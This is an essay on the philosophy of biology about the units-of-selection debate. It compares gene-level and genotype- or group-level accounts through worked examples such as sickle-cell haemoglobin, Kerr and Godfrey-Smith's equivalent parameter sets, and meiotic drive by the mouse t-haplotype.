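Waters, Sterelny and Kitcher, in their joint reply to Sober, called the search for the real unit of selection "muddled metaphysics". Lloyd answers that biologists have to settle much of that question before they can write down the gene-level model.

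Her best example is the t-allele of the house mouse. It gets into far more than half of a heterozygous male's sperm, but males with two copies are sterile. Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that the allele was rarer in wild populations than expected from these two effects alone. House mice breed in small groups, and in some groups every male had two copies, so the females had no fertile mates and the group died out, along with its t-alleles. Adding the extinction of groups to Lewontin and Dunn's model substantially changed the predicted frequency of the allele.

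Waters showed how to rewrite this model in terms of genes. A biologist sorts the copies of each allele by their partner allele, the sex of the mouse carrying them, and the kind of breeding group the mouse belongs to, then averages their success across these environments. Lloyd asks how Waters would know to include the breeding group among the environments. He had conceded that whether females become trapped among sterile males is as much an empirical question for a genic selectionist as for a group selectionist. Lloyd concludes that the genic selectionist has to do the research that the pluralists dismissed as quibbling. She is right about the mice, because whether groups die out for lack of a fertile male is a factual question, even if it may be a quibble whether to call a breeding group a unit or an environment.

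Lloyd's second objection is to the claim that there are no interactors. Each layer of environment in the gene-level model of the mice corresponds to an interactor in the ordinary model, with the same fitnesses and the same causes under a different name. The pluralists also borrowed their methods for finding the layers. Sterelny and Kitcher took screening off, which Brandon had used to identify interactors, and applied it to alleles. Waters suggested using Lloyd's own method, which is to look for a higher-level contribution to fitness that is more than the sum of the parts' contributions. Lloyd doesn't object to the borrowing, but she thinks that people who use these methods have taken a side in the debate they claim to have left. Her objection is stronger against Sterelny and Kitcher than against Waters, who did not deny that selection has targets.

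Lloyd's third and most ambitious objection is that the pluralists have no independent account of genic causes, because they build every gene-level model from a higher-level one. For example, Sterelny and Kitcher calculated the fitness of A from the genotype fitnesses and then reassigned those figures to alleles. Lloyd grants that scientists sometimes change a model's variables and causal structure together, a point she credits to the philosopher Robert Cummins. But they do so when they can observe differences that the old variables left out. The pluralists change the variables without adding any observations, so in her view they have no grounds for claiming new causes.

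### What a biologist must know before sorting the alleles

We can test the third objection on the malarial population. Suppose a biologist knows only that S has a frequency of 0.3 and that 4,560 of the 6,000 copies of S among 10,000 newborns survive. She wants to divide the copies into environments in which S has a single effect.

First she needs to know which copies share a body, so she has to identify both alleles in every newborn. Then she has to find out which features of a copy's surroundings affect its survival. Sorting the copies of S by their carriers' eye colour will presumably show that about 76 per cent survive in every class, but sorting them by partner will show that all 1,440 lost copies were paired with another S. She also needs to know whether malaria is present, because without it, sorting the copies of A by partner would give different figures.

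Lloyd is right about the information. A biologist who has sorted the copies by partner and counted the survivors has the genotype fitnesses, whatever she calls them. Whenever she observes a lost copy, she also observes a person's death, and the 1,440 copies of S were lost in 720 deaths. But she did not have to start with the theory that selection acts on genotypes. She could have tried different ways of sorting until she found a pattern. Lloyd shows that the published gene-level models came from higher-level models, but not that every such model must.

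It is also unclear what follows about causes, because how someone learned about a cause and which calculation came first don't determine what depends on what. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune caused the irregularities. Lloyd says she is not defending a theory of causation in her paper. Without one, she can show that the genic account adds no causes to the genotypic account, but not that alleles are not among the causes both accounts share.

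She adds an argument that Lewontin gave her in correspondence. A biologist who knows the frequency of S and its fitness beside each kind of partner still can't predict the next generation without knowing how often S occurs beside each partner. Allele frequencies determine this under random mating, but not in general. In the heavily inbred population, S had a frequency of 0.1, and 55 per cent of its copies were beside another S, compared with 10 per cent under random mating. Although the contextual fitnesses are the same in both populations, S falls to 0.064 among the survivors in the inbred population and rises to 0.101 in the randomly mating one. The biologist must look at pairs to learn which kind of population she has. Otherwise she has to measure the average fitness of each allele afresh in every generation, which would leave her unable to predict anything.

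This shows that allele frequencies and allele fitnesses are not always enough. A pluralist can repair the account by adding, for each allele, the proportion of its copies that occur beside each partner. Lloyd would reply, correctly, that these proportions are genotype frequencies under another name. But she and Lewontin point out that genotype-level models have a similar gap. Parents don't pass on their genotypes whole, so a biologist who tracks genotypes needs a rule about alleles to get from one generation to the next.

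Lloyd concludes that an adequate account of selection must combine information from several levels. She calls this a strong form of pluralism and objects when pluralists call views like hers "monism". Waters uses "pluralism" to mean that any of several accounts can be adequate. The two views are less opposed than they sound, because a gene-level account that includes partners and their frequencies already combines levels.

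### Changing one thing at a time

Waters replied to Lloyd in 2005 that the rival theories of selection are different ways of dividing up the same causes, and that they do not differ on whether high-level and low-level causes exist. He supported this with James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation.

On Woodward's theory, X causes Y if some change made to X alone would change Y, at least in some circumstances. "Alone" matters because two things can vary together without either causing the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure. A cause need not have the same effect in all circumstances, so the theory has no requirement like Sober and Lewontin's uniform-effect condition.

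The table lists some possible interventions in the malarial population. Suppose malaria causes all the deaths among AA people and none among SS people. M is the neutral variant that always accompanies S.

| Change | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one A with S in an AA person | 0.9 | 1 |
| Replace the A with S in an AS person | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace both alleles in an AA person with S | 0.9 | 0.2 |
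| Remove malaria from an AA person's surroundings | 0.9 | 1 |
| Remove malaria from an AS person's surroundings | 1 | 1 |
| Remove malaria from an SS person's surroundings | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remove M and leave S in an AS person | 1 | 1 |

The allele, the pair and malaria are all causes of survival by this test, and M is not. Their effects also depend on one another. If an experimenter removes malaria first, replacing one A with an S in an AA person has no effect, because that person's chance of survival is already 1. S improves survival only if malaria is present and the other allele is A. The theory gives no reason to treat one of these conditions as part of the cause and the other as background.

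Waters applied the theory to Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of. He concluded that the distinction separates real causes from things that merely accompany them but doesn't determine the level at which selection acts. The table illustrates why. An experimenter can remove M and keep S, or muffle a heart while it keeps pumping, because these are separate things. But she can't change the pair AS without changing at least one of its alleles, or replace an allele without changing the pair. So no experiment can separate the effects of the pair from those of its alleles, as an experiment can for S and M.

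She can change how the alleles are distributed among bodies while keeping the supply of each allele the same. If she starts with 200 fertilised eggs of genotype AS, she can exchange alleles between them so that 100 become AA and 100 become SS. There are 200 copies of each allele before and after the exchange. In the malarial population, all 200 AS eggs would have survived, but after the exchange only 110 do (90 AA and 20 SS). In the second population, where each S lowers survival by 0.17 whichever allele it is paired with, about 162 survive either way.

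The way alleles are paired is therefore a cause of survival in the malarial population but not in the second. This supports Lloyd's insistence that the higher-level fact is real. It doesn't refute Waters, who would say that the experimenter had moved 200 copies of S from one environment to another. Both can predict the loss of 90 people, but only by mentioning each allele's partner.

The same test shows that the choice of description has limits. In the ten flocks, giving allele B to a single bird hardly helps it, but moving that bird from an unwatchful flock to a watchful one raises its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. Waters's pluralism permits a gene-level account that correctly attributes this benefit to the other copies of B in the flock, but it doesn't support the false claim that the benefit comes from the bird's own copy.

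### When causes come entwined

Some philosophers doubt that interventions can always separate the contributions of different levels. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson (2003), in *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection*, argues that levels are often "entwined". They reliably occur together and make no distinct contributions to fitness, much as two winds can merge into a gale whose damage belongs to neither wind separately. (He is not David Sloan Wilson, the biologist who works with Sober.)

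In Wilson's example, animals live in nests that outsiders try to invade. Some unusually large individuals defend the nest by blocking its holes with their bodies. They need more food than the others, so a nest does best with a certain proportion of them. But they can grow large only in a nest that is hard to invade, because the division of labour there frees others to forage. Selection within nests favours large individuals until they reach the best proportion, and selection between nests favours nests close to that proportion. Each process strengthens the other. Wilson concludes that there may be no fact about how much of the change is due to selection among individuals and how much to selection among groups.

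He extends this to the properties themselves. Since all the large animals are hole-blockers and all the hole-blockers are large, he holds that there is selection for both and that natural selection can't distinguish them. This is harder to accept, because an experimenter could plug the holes with wax in nests that have no large animals and see whether invaders still get in. Wilson acknowledges that experiments can separate such properties, but says they do so by altering the relationship between them. Removing M from a chromosome does that too, and the result still shows that M does nothing. On Woodward's theory, a property is a cause if changing it would have an effect, whether or not the change ever happens in nature.

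His claim about apportioning causes is stronger, and sickle-cell disease supports it. An SS person's chance of survival is 0.7 lower than an AA person's. If we replace the two alleles one at a time, the first replacement adds 0.1 and the second subtracts 0.8, whichever copy we replace first. Both copies cause the loss, but we can't attribute one part of it to the mother's copy and the rest to the father's. In the second population, each copy accounts for a loss of 0.17, for a total of 0.34. So whether we can divide responsibility depends on how the causes combine, which biologists can find out by experiment.

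Wilson also discusses the biologist Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles. Wade bred from the groups whose populations grew fastest, and compared them with randomly chosen groups and with groups in which selection acted only among individuals. Under some conditions, selecting whole groups had a significantly stronger effect than selection among individuals. Yet population size in these beetles depends partly on how often they eat one another, which is an individual behaviour. Sterelny had suggested redescribing such results as the evolution of a gene, perhaps one for synchronised breeding, that helps only in certain groups. Wilson accepts that redescription but denies that it makes the gene more fundamental than the group.

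### Disagreements about facts and about divisions

Any description has to be consistent with Wade's result. A biologist who chooses whole groups of beetles gets a different population from one who chooses individuals, and a pluralist can't change that by treating everything outside the gene as environment. Lewontin and Dunn's finding about the mice and the loss of 90 people when the AS pairs are broken up are facts of the same kind. In all these cases, someone who denied the higher-level cause would make a wrong prediction.

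No experiment of this kind can settle whether the allele paired with S belongs to the selected thing or to its environment. Nor can it show whether the malarial population contains one selection process among three genotypes or two processes among alleles with different partners. Waters and Lloyd predict the same deaths and agree that the partner matters. If "unit of selection" means a group or body whose state affects which genes get copied, Lloyd is right that the question is factual and that gene-level accounts do not avoid it. If it means the only correct boundary of the selected thing, Waters is right that there may be no such boundary.

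Their argument over whether gene-level accounts are equivalent to higher-level ones is partly about fact and partly about classification. An account limited to allele frequencies and contextual fitnesses fails in the inbred population, and that is a matter of fact. The account succeeds if it also records how often each allele occurs beside each partner. Whether it is then still "genic" is a question of classification, which depends on what a gene-level account may include.

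A pragmatic theory of causation could make the choice of line matter more. On such a theory, the true causal laws are those in the most efficient set for predicting and intervening in events. If gene-level descriptions kept biologists from using that set, they would misrepresent the causes, even if all their figures were correct. For sickle-cell disease, the most efficient description depends on the task. A genetic counsellor advising two AS parents will want genotypes, because each child has a one-quarter chance of being SS. A historian tracing how S spread along trade routes will find it easier to follow the allele. The theory would favour one level only if there were some way to rank these tasks, and it is hard to see what in the biology could provide one.

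## What follows if the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent? Kerr and Godfrey-Smith

Waters and Lloyd disagreed about how much a gene-level account must contain to match a higher-level one. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, worked this out exactly for a simple kind of population, in which "particles" of two types, A and B, form groups of n members. The number of copies a particle leaves depends on its own type and its group's make-up. The groups then break up, the parents die, and the offspring form new groups.

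The particles can be animals in social groups, the case that had provoked most of the argument over group selection. They can also be alleles. Every fertilised egg brings two alleles together at a locus, so a genotype can be treated as a group of two alleles.

### Two sets of numbers for one process

A biologist can assign fitness only to the particles and treat the group as part of their surroundings. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call this the contextual approach. For groups with i members of type A, it uses

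- α_i, the number of copies each A can expect to leave
- β_i, the number of copies each B can expect to leave

In their collective approach, she assigns fitness to whole groups and records separately how the members divide the output:

- π_i, the total number of copies the group produces
- φ_i, the fraction of those copies that are A's

Either set can be calculated from the other:

(1) π_i = i·α_i + (n − i)·β_i

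(2) φ_i = i·α_i / [i·α_i + (n − i)·β_i]

(3) α_i = φ_i·π_i / i

(4) β_i = (1 − φ_i)·π_i / (n − i)

In a group with only one type, there is no figure for the missing type, and the term that contains it drops out.

For sickle-cell haemoglobin, n is 2 and S takes the place of B. With the illustrative fitnesses, the numbers are:

| | AA (i = 2) | AS (i = 1) | SS (i = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per A (α) | 0.9 | 1 | none present |
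| Copies per S (β) | none present | 1 | 0.2 |
| Output of the pair (π) | 1.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A's share of the output (φ) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An AS pair produces two copies, half of them A, so equation (3) gives α₁ = 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1, the value in the top row. The π values are twice the genotype fitnesses. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith point out that the textbook equations of population genetics already take the collective form, with φ₁ fixed at one half because meiosis is normally fair.

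The equivalence holds for contextual fitnesses, not marginal ones. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith say in a note that they use "fitness of an allele" differently from Sober and Lewontin, who meant the average over genotypes. Their result therefore does not restore the information that averaging loses. It weakens Lloyd's complaint that pluralists derive every gene-level model from a higher-level one, because each model can be derived from the other. It does not affect her point about evidence, since nobody can measure α₁ without finding out which alleles share a body.

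### Fitnesses also need a rule for forming groups

Neither set of numbers is enough to predict evolution. To find the frequency of A after one round of selection, a biologist also needs the frequencies of the three kinds of pair, f₂, f₁ and f₀:

p′ = (f₂·α₂ + ½·f₁·α₁) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies per allele. If S has a frequency of 0.3 and mating is random, f₂ is 0.49 and f₁ is 0.42, so p′ = (0.441 + 0.21) / 0.879 = 0.741. To go one generation further, she needs the new pair frequencies, which the formula does not supply.

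A description is dynamically sufficient if its fixed rules and the present values of its variables determine their future values. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith achieve dynamic sufficiency by adding a rule that gives the frequency of each kind of group for any frequency of A. Random mating is one such rule. Another might be that a population always has half as many heterozygotes as random mating would produce, as in the inbred population with S at 0.1. Under that rule, S falls from 0.1 to 0.064, then to 0.042, and eventually disappears. Under random mating, with the same α, β, π and φ values, S rises slowly to 0.111.

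In *The Dimensions of Selection*, Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin (1993) had already examined how such mathematical requirements relate to causal questions about units of selection. These requirements concern the "state space", the set of variables a model uses to describe a population. In *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008) argue that most models of sexual populations have to switch back and forth between genic and genotypic spaces, and that unstated assumptions usually hide the switches. The haemoglobin model switches twice in every generation, from genotypes to alleles at meiosis and back to genotypes at random mating.

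The line between fitnesses and group formation can shift. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show this with a parasitic worm that lives in the livers of cows and sheep. Snails eat the worm's eggs, and ants eat the young worms in the snails' slime. One worm may form a cyst in the ant's brain, which makes the ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. The worm in the brain dies, but the others reach a new host.

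In their simplified version, three eggs enter a snail at random, each worm doubles, and all six enter one ant. Some worms, the altruists, are willing to form the cyst, and a group without altruists has only a 0.1 chance of reaching a host. If groups of six formed at random, a rare altruist would usually be the only one in its group and would die. But because each worm doubles, altruists come at least in pairs, so each has a one-half chance of surviving, and the type can spread.

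A biologist who counts groups in the ant will call doubling a departure from random grouping. One who counts groups in the snail will find that grouping is random and that doubling has changed the fitnesses. A lone altruist can expect one surviving offspring, while a worm in a group without altruists can expect only 0.2. Both biologists will predict that altruists increase when rare.

### Switching between the two views

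Kerr and Godfrey-Smith illustrate the value of having both descriptions with a bicycle contest. Two riders on a tandem share 20 dollars if they finish in time. Each can spend a dollar on shoes that clip to the pedals or ride in sneakers. The team is certain to win if both have the shoes, has an even chance if one does, and cannot win if neither does. The expected payoffs are:

| | Partner has the shoes | Partner has sneakers |
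|---|---|---|
| Rider buys the shoes | $9 | $4 |
| Rider keeps to sneakers | $5 | $0 |

In the collective description, teams with two, one and no investors expect to earn 18, 9 and 0 dollars, and the investor in a mixed team gets four-ninths of its earnings. Investors in mixed teams earn less than their partners, but teams with more investors earn more. Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others* (1998) defines altruism as behaviour that lowers relative fitness within groups and raises the fitness of groups, and investing fits that definition. In the contextual description, a rider who buys the shoes gains four dollars whoever the partner is, which looks like self-interest. If dollars stand for offspring and teams form at random, investors take over in either description. David Sloan Wilson calls such behaviour "weak altruism", while the biologist Alan Grafen preferred "self-interested refusal to be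 spiteful".

The Prisoner's Dilemma also fits Sober and Wilson's definition. With the usual payoffs, pairs with two, one and no cooperators earn totals of 6, 5 and 2 points. But defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 point more if the partner defects, so cooperators die out under random pairing. This difference from the bicycle contest is easy to see in the contextual numbers, while the collective numbers show more clearly how much a group produces and how its members share it.

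Kerr and Godfrey-Smith predict the outcome by comparing α_(i+1) with β_i, that is, by asking whether the last member to join a group would do better as an A or as a B. For haemoglobin, an allele that joins an A allele has a fitness of 1 if it is S and 0.9 if it is A. An allele that joins an S allele has a fitness of 1 if it is A and 0.2 if it is S. Under random mating, each allele therefore increases when rare, so neither can drive out the other. An experimenter who replaced one allele and left its partner alone would find the same differences, 0.1 and 0.8. John Maynard Smith compared heterozygote superiority with hawks and doves in 1987, and later wrote a *Commentary on Kerr and Godfrey-Smith* (2002).

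Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call their position "gestalt-switching pluralism", after pictures that a viewer can see in two ways. They claim that the two sets of fitnesses contain the same information, that each makes some facts easier to see and others harder, and that being able to switch between them helps biologists understand even a single case better. They say explicitly that they are not assessing whether group selection is a causal force. They also do not argue that lower-level descriptions are generally better, or that pluralism is a good policy everywhere. Godfrey-Smith later limited the collective view to populations that really divide into groups, which excludes individuals on a grid who affect only their neighbours.

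Their claim is therefore weaker than that of Waters or of Sterelny and Kitcher, who held that gene-level accounts identify causes. The neutral variant M shows why mathematical equivalence cannot establish the stronger claim. M always accompanies S, so it has the same α, β, π and φ values as S, and the four equations translate them just as accurately. Yet M has no effect on anyone's survival in either version.

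Kerr and Godfrey-Smith took Sober and Wilson to hold that individual-level accounts of altruism predict correctly but do not explain. Sober and Wilson replied that they had never claimed such accounts always fail to explain or to capture causes. They also objected to assigning the parameters α and β to one perspective and π and φ to the other, since someone who believes in group selection can use α and β too. This objection is fair, and it makes equivalence less relevant to the causal dispute. If both sides can use both sets of parameters, a biologist's choice between them does not show what she thinks the causes are.

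### The claim that the models predict differently

In *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* (2006), Brandon and Nijhout argued that a genic selectionist must expect chance to dominate at equilibrium. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?*, which appeared in 2011, although a manuscript copy is dated 2014.

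Weinberger notes that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's result is not an answer to Brandon and Nijhout, who acknowledged the result themselves. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith compared two ways of writing a single model, whereas Brandon and Nijhout compared a genotypic model with one that uses the marginal difference between alleles. To decide whether selection or drift "dominates", Brandon and Nijhout adapted limits from the biologist Joan Roughgarden, who took a value of 4Ns around 1 as a useful dividing line, where N is the effective population size and s the genotypic selection coefficient. Weinberger's own answer is that these limits classify a model's predictions without adding any. Two models can therefore lead to different classifications of a population while predicting the same frequencies.

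When chance raises the frequency of S from 0.111 to 0.2 in the malarial population, it falls to 0.186 in one generation, given marginal fitnesses of 0.84 for S and 0.92 for A. The collective numbers give the same result. At a frequency of 0.2, the proportions of AA, AS and SS are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the average output per pair is 0.64 × 1.8 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 1.808. The S copies in that output come to 0.32 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.336, and 0.336 / 1.808 is 0.186. Both calculations give 0.175 and 0.166 for the next two generations.

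The two descriptions also give the same predictions about drift. In the standard model, the next generation's alleles are a random draw from a large pool of sperm and eggs. With an effective population size of 200 people, chance typically moves the frequency of S about 1.6 percentage points from its equilibrium of 0.111 in one generation, and selection then removes about a tenth of the deviation. Chance therefore has the larger effect from one generation to the next, but repeated selection usually keeps S within about 4 points of equilibrium for a long time. A genic model can predict this too if it includes the rule by which marginal fitnesses change with frequency.

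Brandon and Nijhout argued that only the genotypic model represents selection as actively maintaining the equilibrium. But the genic model with its rule does distinguish a population in which the frequency of S returns to 0.186 from one without selection, in which it would stay at 0.2 on average. Weinberger accepts that the genic model is less informative, so his reply answers the objection that the model predicts falsely but not the objection that it leaves out causes.

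### Correct sums that disagree about the level

Biologists also divide evolutionary change into parts and attribute each part to a level. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, compares two methods that always add up to the same total. The multilevel form of the Price equation divides a trait's covariance with fitness into a part between groups and a part within them. Contextual analysis fits individual fitness w to an equation with the individual's own trait z and the group's average trait Z:

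w = a + b·z + c·Z

It attributes change to individuals if b is not zero and to groups if c is not zero.

These methods can give different answers even in very simple cases. Suppose that fast deer have a 0.8 chance of survival and slow deer 0.4, whatever herd they live in. One herd of 100 has 90 fast deer and another has 10. The beavers are the two groups from Sterelny and Griffiths's discussion, where builders do slightly worse than idlers but everyone does better in the group with the good dam. For the tadpoles, imagine two ponds of 100, each with food for exactly 60 survivors, in which strong tadpoles are twice as likely to survive as weak ones. One pond has 80 strong tadpoles and the other 20. The table gives the change in the frequency of fast deer, builders and strong tadpoles, in percentage points:

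| | Deer | Beavers | Tadpoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation, between groups | +10.7 | +9.8 | 0 |
| Price equation, within groups | +6.0 | −1.4 | +11.1 |
| Contextual analysis, group trait | 0 | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| Contextual analysis, individual trait | +16.7 | −3.8 | +17.4 |
| Total change (rounded) | +16.7 | +8.5 | +11.1 |

The herd with more fast deer survives better, so the Price equation attributes much of the change to selection between herds. But a deer's companions make no difference to its survival, so contextual analysis correctly attributes no effect to the herd. Okasha calls such a group difference a cross-level by-product.

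The tadpole example raises the opposite problem. A strong tadpole always survives in the pond with few strong rivals but has only a two-thirds chance in the other, so contextual analysis attributes an effect to the group. Yet both ponds produce 60 survivors. The biologist Charles Goodnight has argued that in such cases selection between groups is real and exactly cancels the effect of individual selection on the groups. Krupp replies that the fixed resources already explain why the groups do equally well. His explanation is simpler for the ponds, where a tadpole's rivals affect its chances without any competition between ponds.

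The two methods agree when applied to haemoglobin, with each person treated as a group of two alleles. When meiosis is fair, the two alleles in a person have the same fitness, so there is no selection within the group and both methods attribute all the change to selection between organisms. But they give the same result for the population where each S lowers survival by 0.17 regardless of its partner, and for the neutral variant M. The methods reflect the fact that alleles in a body share its fate, but they can't be used to identify which alleles affect that fate.

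### Drawing the causes before doing the sums

Krupp concludes that no statistical method can replace knowledge of how a trait works. He adopts Okasha's 2016 proposal to represent that knowledge in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Under Okasha's rule, the level at which selection acts depends on whose fitness the trait directly affects. If an individual's trait directly affects its own survival or reproduction, selection acts on individuals. If a group's trait directly affects the success of the group as a whole, and its members gain or lose as a result, selection acts on groups.

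Krupp draws a more general kind of graph than Okasha's, one that does not require effects to be linear. He also replaces group averages with the traits and fitness of a "vehicle", meaning something that binds the fates of its members together. The average speed of a deer herd, for example, is only a summary of the deer, and no arrow leads from it to their survival.

A graph for sickle-cell haemoglobin would look like this:

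S and its partner allele → altered haemoglobin in the red cells → the person's survival → copies of both alleles

By Okasha's rule, this is selection on organisms, because the alleles' success depends on the person's survival. Brandon's screening-off test picked out whatever was closest to the outcome, so adding an intermediate step could change its result. Adding the deformation of the red cells as a step doesn't change the result of Okasha's rule, because the alleles' success still depends on the person's survival.

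But the graph has the same form in the population where S is equally harmful with either partner. Sober and Lewontin could accept selection against the single allele there, while Okasha's rule still places selection at the level of the organism. These answers are compatible because Sober and Lewontin's is about which factor makes the difference to survival, while Okasha's is about which entity's survival is affected. A pluralist like Waters could accept every arrow in the graph and still choose to track S, because the allele is one of the causes shown.

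To draw the graph for the beavers, a biologist has to find out what kills them, because the four survival rates are compatible with two different graphs. If the dam helps each beaver escape predators, arrows run from the dam to the survival of individuals. If the dam's failure would drown the whole colony, an arrow runs from the dam to the colony's survival.

### Can one level change on its own?

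Bourrat (2024) argues more generally, in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, that selection on groups cannot be independent of selection on their members in any strong sense, because groups consist of those members. Yet biologists often describe selection at the two levels as pulling in opposite directions, which suggests that one could change without the other. Bourrat allows for a weaker independence that is consistent with groups' dependence on their members, and tests whether the usual methods satisfy it.

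His example has two groups of two particles, with trait values of 1 and 2 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. Each particle leaves as many offspring as its trait value. He then changes the trait of one particle from 2 to 1 without changing how many offspring it has. In the Price equation, the strength of selection within that particle's group falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as expected, but the strength of selection between the groups rises from 0.5 to 1. In a similar example for contextual analysis, the individual-level figure falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the group-level figure rises from 0.25 to 0.85. He concludes that neither method separates selection at one level from selection at the other, and proposes a different division of the Price equation that he argues does.

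Bourrat also questions the distinction between measuring a group's success by how many new members it produces and by how many new groups it produces. Okasha had argued that the two measures can diverge. Bourrat argued in 2015 and again in 2021 that they cannot diverge in the long run if groups have a maximum size, because producing ever more members then requires producing more groups. Genotypes are an extreme case. A person has exactly two alleles at the locus and passes one to each child, so the number of copies passed on equals the number of children.

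His test is strict, because changing one member of a group always changes the group's average. Changing several members at once can leave the average unchanged, but he considers this too special a case to establish independence in general. Such compensating changes can still reveal something about causes. Exchanging alleles between AS eggs showed the effect of pairing because it left the supply of each allele unchanged. Replacing one allele at a time could not have separated the effect of pairing from the effect of supply.

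## Genes that gain at the expense of others in the same organism

In a person with genotype AS, neither allele can leave more copies than the other, because they share a body and each gets into half of the sperm or eggs. In meiotic drive, one allele of a heterozygote gets into more than half, and so leaves more copies than the other. Even critics of the gene's-eye view count this as genic selection, so it can serve as a standard for judging the disputed cases.

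### Equal organisms, unequal alleles

Suppose an animal has one copy of a driving allele, D, and one of the ordinary allele, d, and passes on an average of two copies at this locus. With fair transmission, it would pass on an average of one copy of each. If D's share is 0.9, the averages are 1.8 copies of D and 0.2 of d. The animal survives as well as others and has as many offspring.

Drive can change allele frequencies even when all genotypes do equally well. Suppose that D has a frequency of 0.1 and drives in both sexes. Under random mating, 1 per cent of the animals are DD and 18 per cent are Dd, so the frequency of D in the next generation is 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.172. Someone who knew only the genotype fitnesses would predict no change, because those fitnesses leave out the fact that Dd animals transmit D more often than d. The malarial population had the opposite problem, since the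 marginal allele fitnesses left out facts about genotypes.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith can describe this case with either of their parameter sets. In the contextual set, when D and d are paired, D has a fitness of 1.8 and d has a fitness of 0.2. In the collective set, the pair has an output of 2 and D's share is 0.9. They point out that an allele's contextual fitness combines the pair's output with the allele's share of it, so it is not just another name for genotype fitness. The two were equal in the haemoglobin case only because meiosis was fair.

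A driver, D, that doesn't reduce its carriers' fitness will spread until it has replaced its rival, d. If it does reduce their fitness, the outcome under random mating depends on which allele leaves more copies when paired with d, and which leaves more when paired with D. In the table, dd animals have an output of 2, and D makes up 0.9 of the copies passed on by Dd animals of both sexes.

| Output of Dd | Output of DD | Beside a d: copies per D, per d | Beside a D: copies per D, per d | Result |
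|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8, 1 | 0.25, 0.2 | D replaces d |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8, 1 | 0, 0.2 | Both persist |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9, 1 | 0.25, 0.1 | Either wins if common enough |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9, 1 | 0.05, 0.1 | D disappears |

In the first row, D takes over even though a DD population has only a quarter of the output of a dd population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith compare this outcome to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the driver as the defector, and the outcome in the second row to the hawk-dove game. Neither game can arise between alleles when meiosis is fair, because both games require one member of a mixed pair to do better than the other.

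### Poisoned sperm

The best-known driver is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a set of variants that mice inherit together on one chromosome. It occupies about a third of chromosome 17, or 30 to 40 million base pairs. Four inversions keep it from recombining with the normal version, written +, so mice inherit it almost as if it were a single allele. It fits Williams's definition of a gene, which requires only that hereditary information change much more slowly than selection acts on it. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, researchers think t has existed for 1.5 to 2 million years.

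A male with one copy of the t-haplotype makes t sperm and + sperm in equal numbers, so the bias arises after the alleles have separated. The t-haplotype works like a poison combined with an antidote. It damages the tails of the + sperm, which swim badly as a result, but leaves the t sperm unharmed. Up to 99 per cent of such a male's offspring therefore inherit t, whereas females with one copy pass it to half of their offspring.

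*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports transmission rates from laboratory crosses. When males with one copy of t mated with normal females, 89.7 per cent of 175 pups inherited it. When normal males mated with females that had one copy, 51.8 per cent of 203 pups did, which does not differ significantly from half. The second cross is a good control for the first because every pup in both is either t/+ or +/+. If t/+ embryos survived better, t would be over-represented in both crosses. It was over-represented only when the father carried it, so the bias almost certainly arises among his sperm.

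When both parents carried t, 78.6 per cent of 109 pups inherited it, and none had two copies. The expected figure, allowing for the death of t/t embryos, was 90.7 per cent. A male transmission rate of about 73 per cent would explain the shortfall if t/+ and +/+ embryos survived equally well. The rate at which males transmit t may therefore depend on the female.

The transmission bias also depends on the male's other genes. *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* notes that transmission reaches 99 per cent only on a "permissive" genetic background, and finds that two forms of one protein have opposite effects on the bias. The review *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* concludes that biased transmission often results from complex interactions among several genetic factors. Since this accepted case of genic selection depends on context, dependence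 on context can't distinguish the disputed cases from it.

### Why t persists, and why it is rare

Most variants of t carry mutations that are lethal in two copies, so t/t embryos die in the womb. These deaths are so predictable that *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size* proposes using t to produce smaller litters of laboratory mice without intervening after birth. If a male carrier passes t to 90 per cent of embryos and a female carrier passes it to half, 45 per cent of their embryos will be t/t.

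But when t is rare, carriers mostly mate with normal mice, and these matings produce no t/t embryos. Male carriers pass t to 90 per cent of their pups and females to 50 per cent, so the number of carriers grows by 40 per cent per generation. As t spreads, more embryos inherit it from both parents and die. These deaths offset t's transmission advantage when two-thirds of adults are carriers. At that point, of every 1,000 embryos, 267 are +/+, 533 are t/+ and 200 are t/t.

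Among these embryos, the frequency of t is 46.7 per cent. The deaths reduce it to 33.3 per cent among adults, and biased transmission then raises it to 46.7 per cent in the next generation's embryos. Comparing only the adults of each generation would show no change, even though selection among the alleles within males would be raising the frequency of t each generation by as much as selection among embryos lowered it.

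In the wild, only about 10 per cent of mice carry t. Wong and Holman (2019), in *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter*, observe that many drivers are much rarer than simple models predict, which suggests that biologists have missed important sources of selection. To look for these sources, Wong and Holman measured the fitness of fruit flies with zero, one or two copies of another driver, Segregation Distorter.

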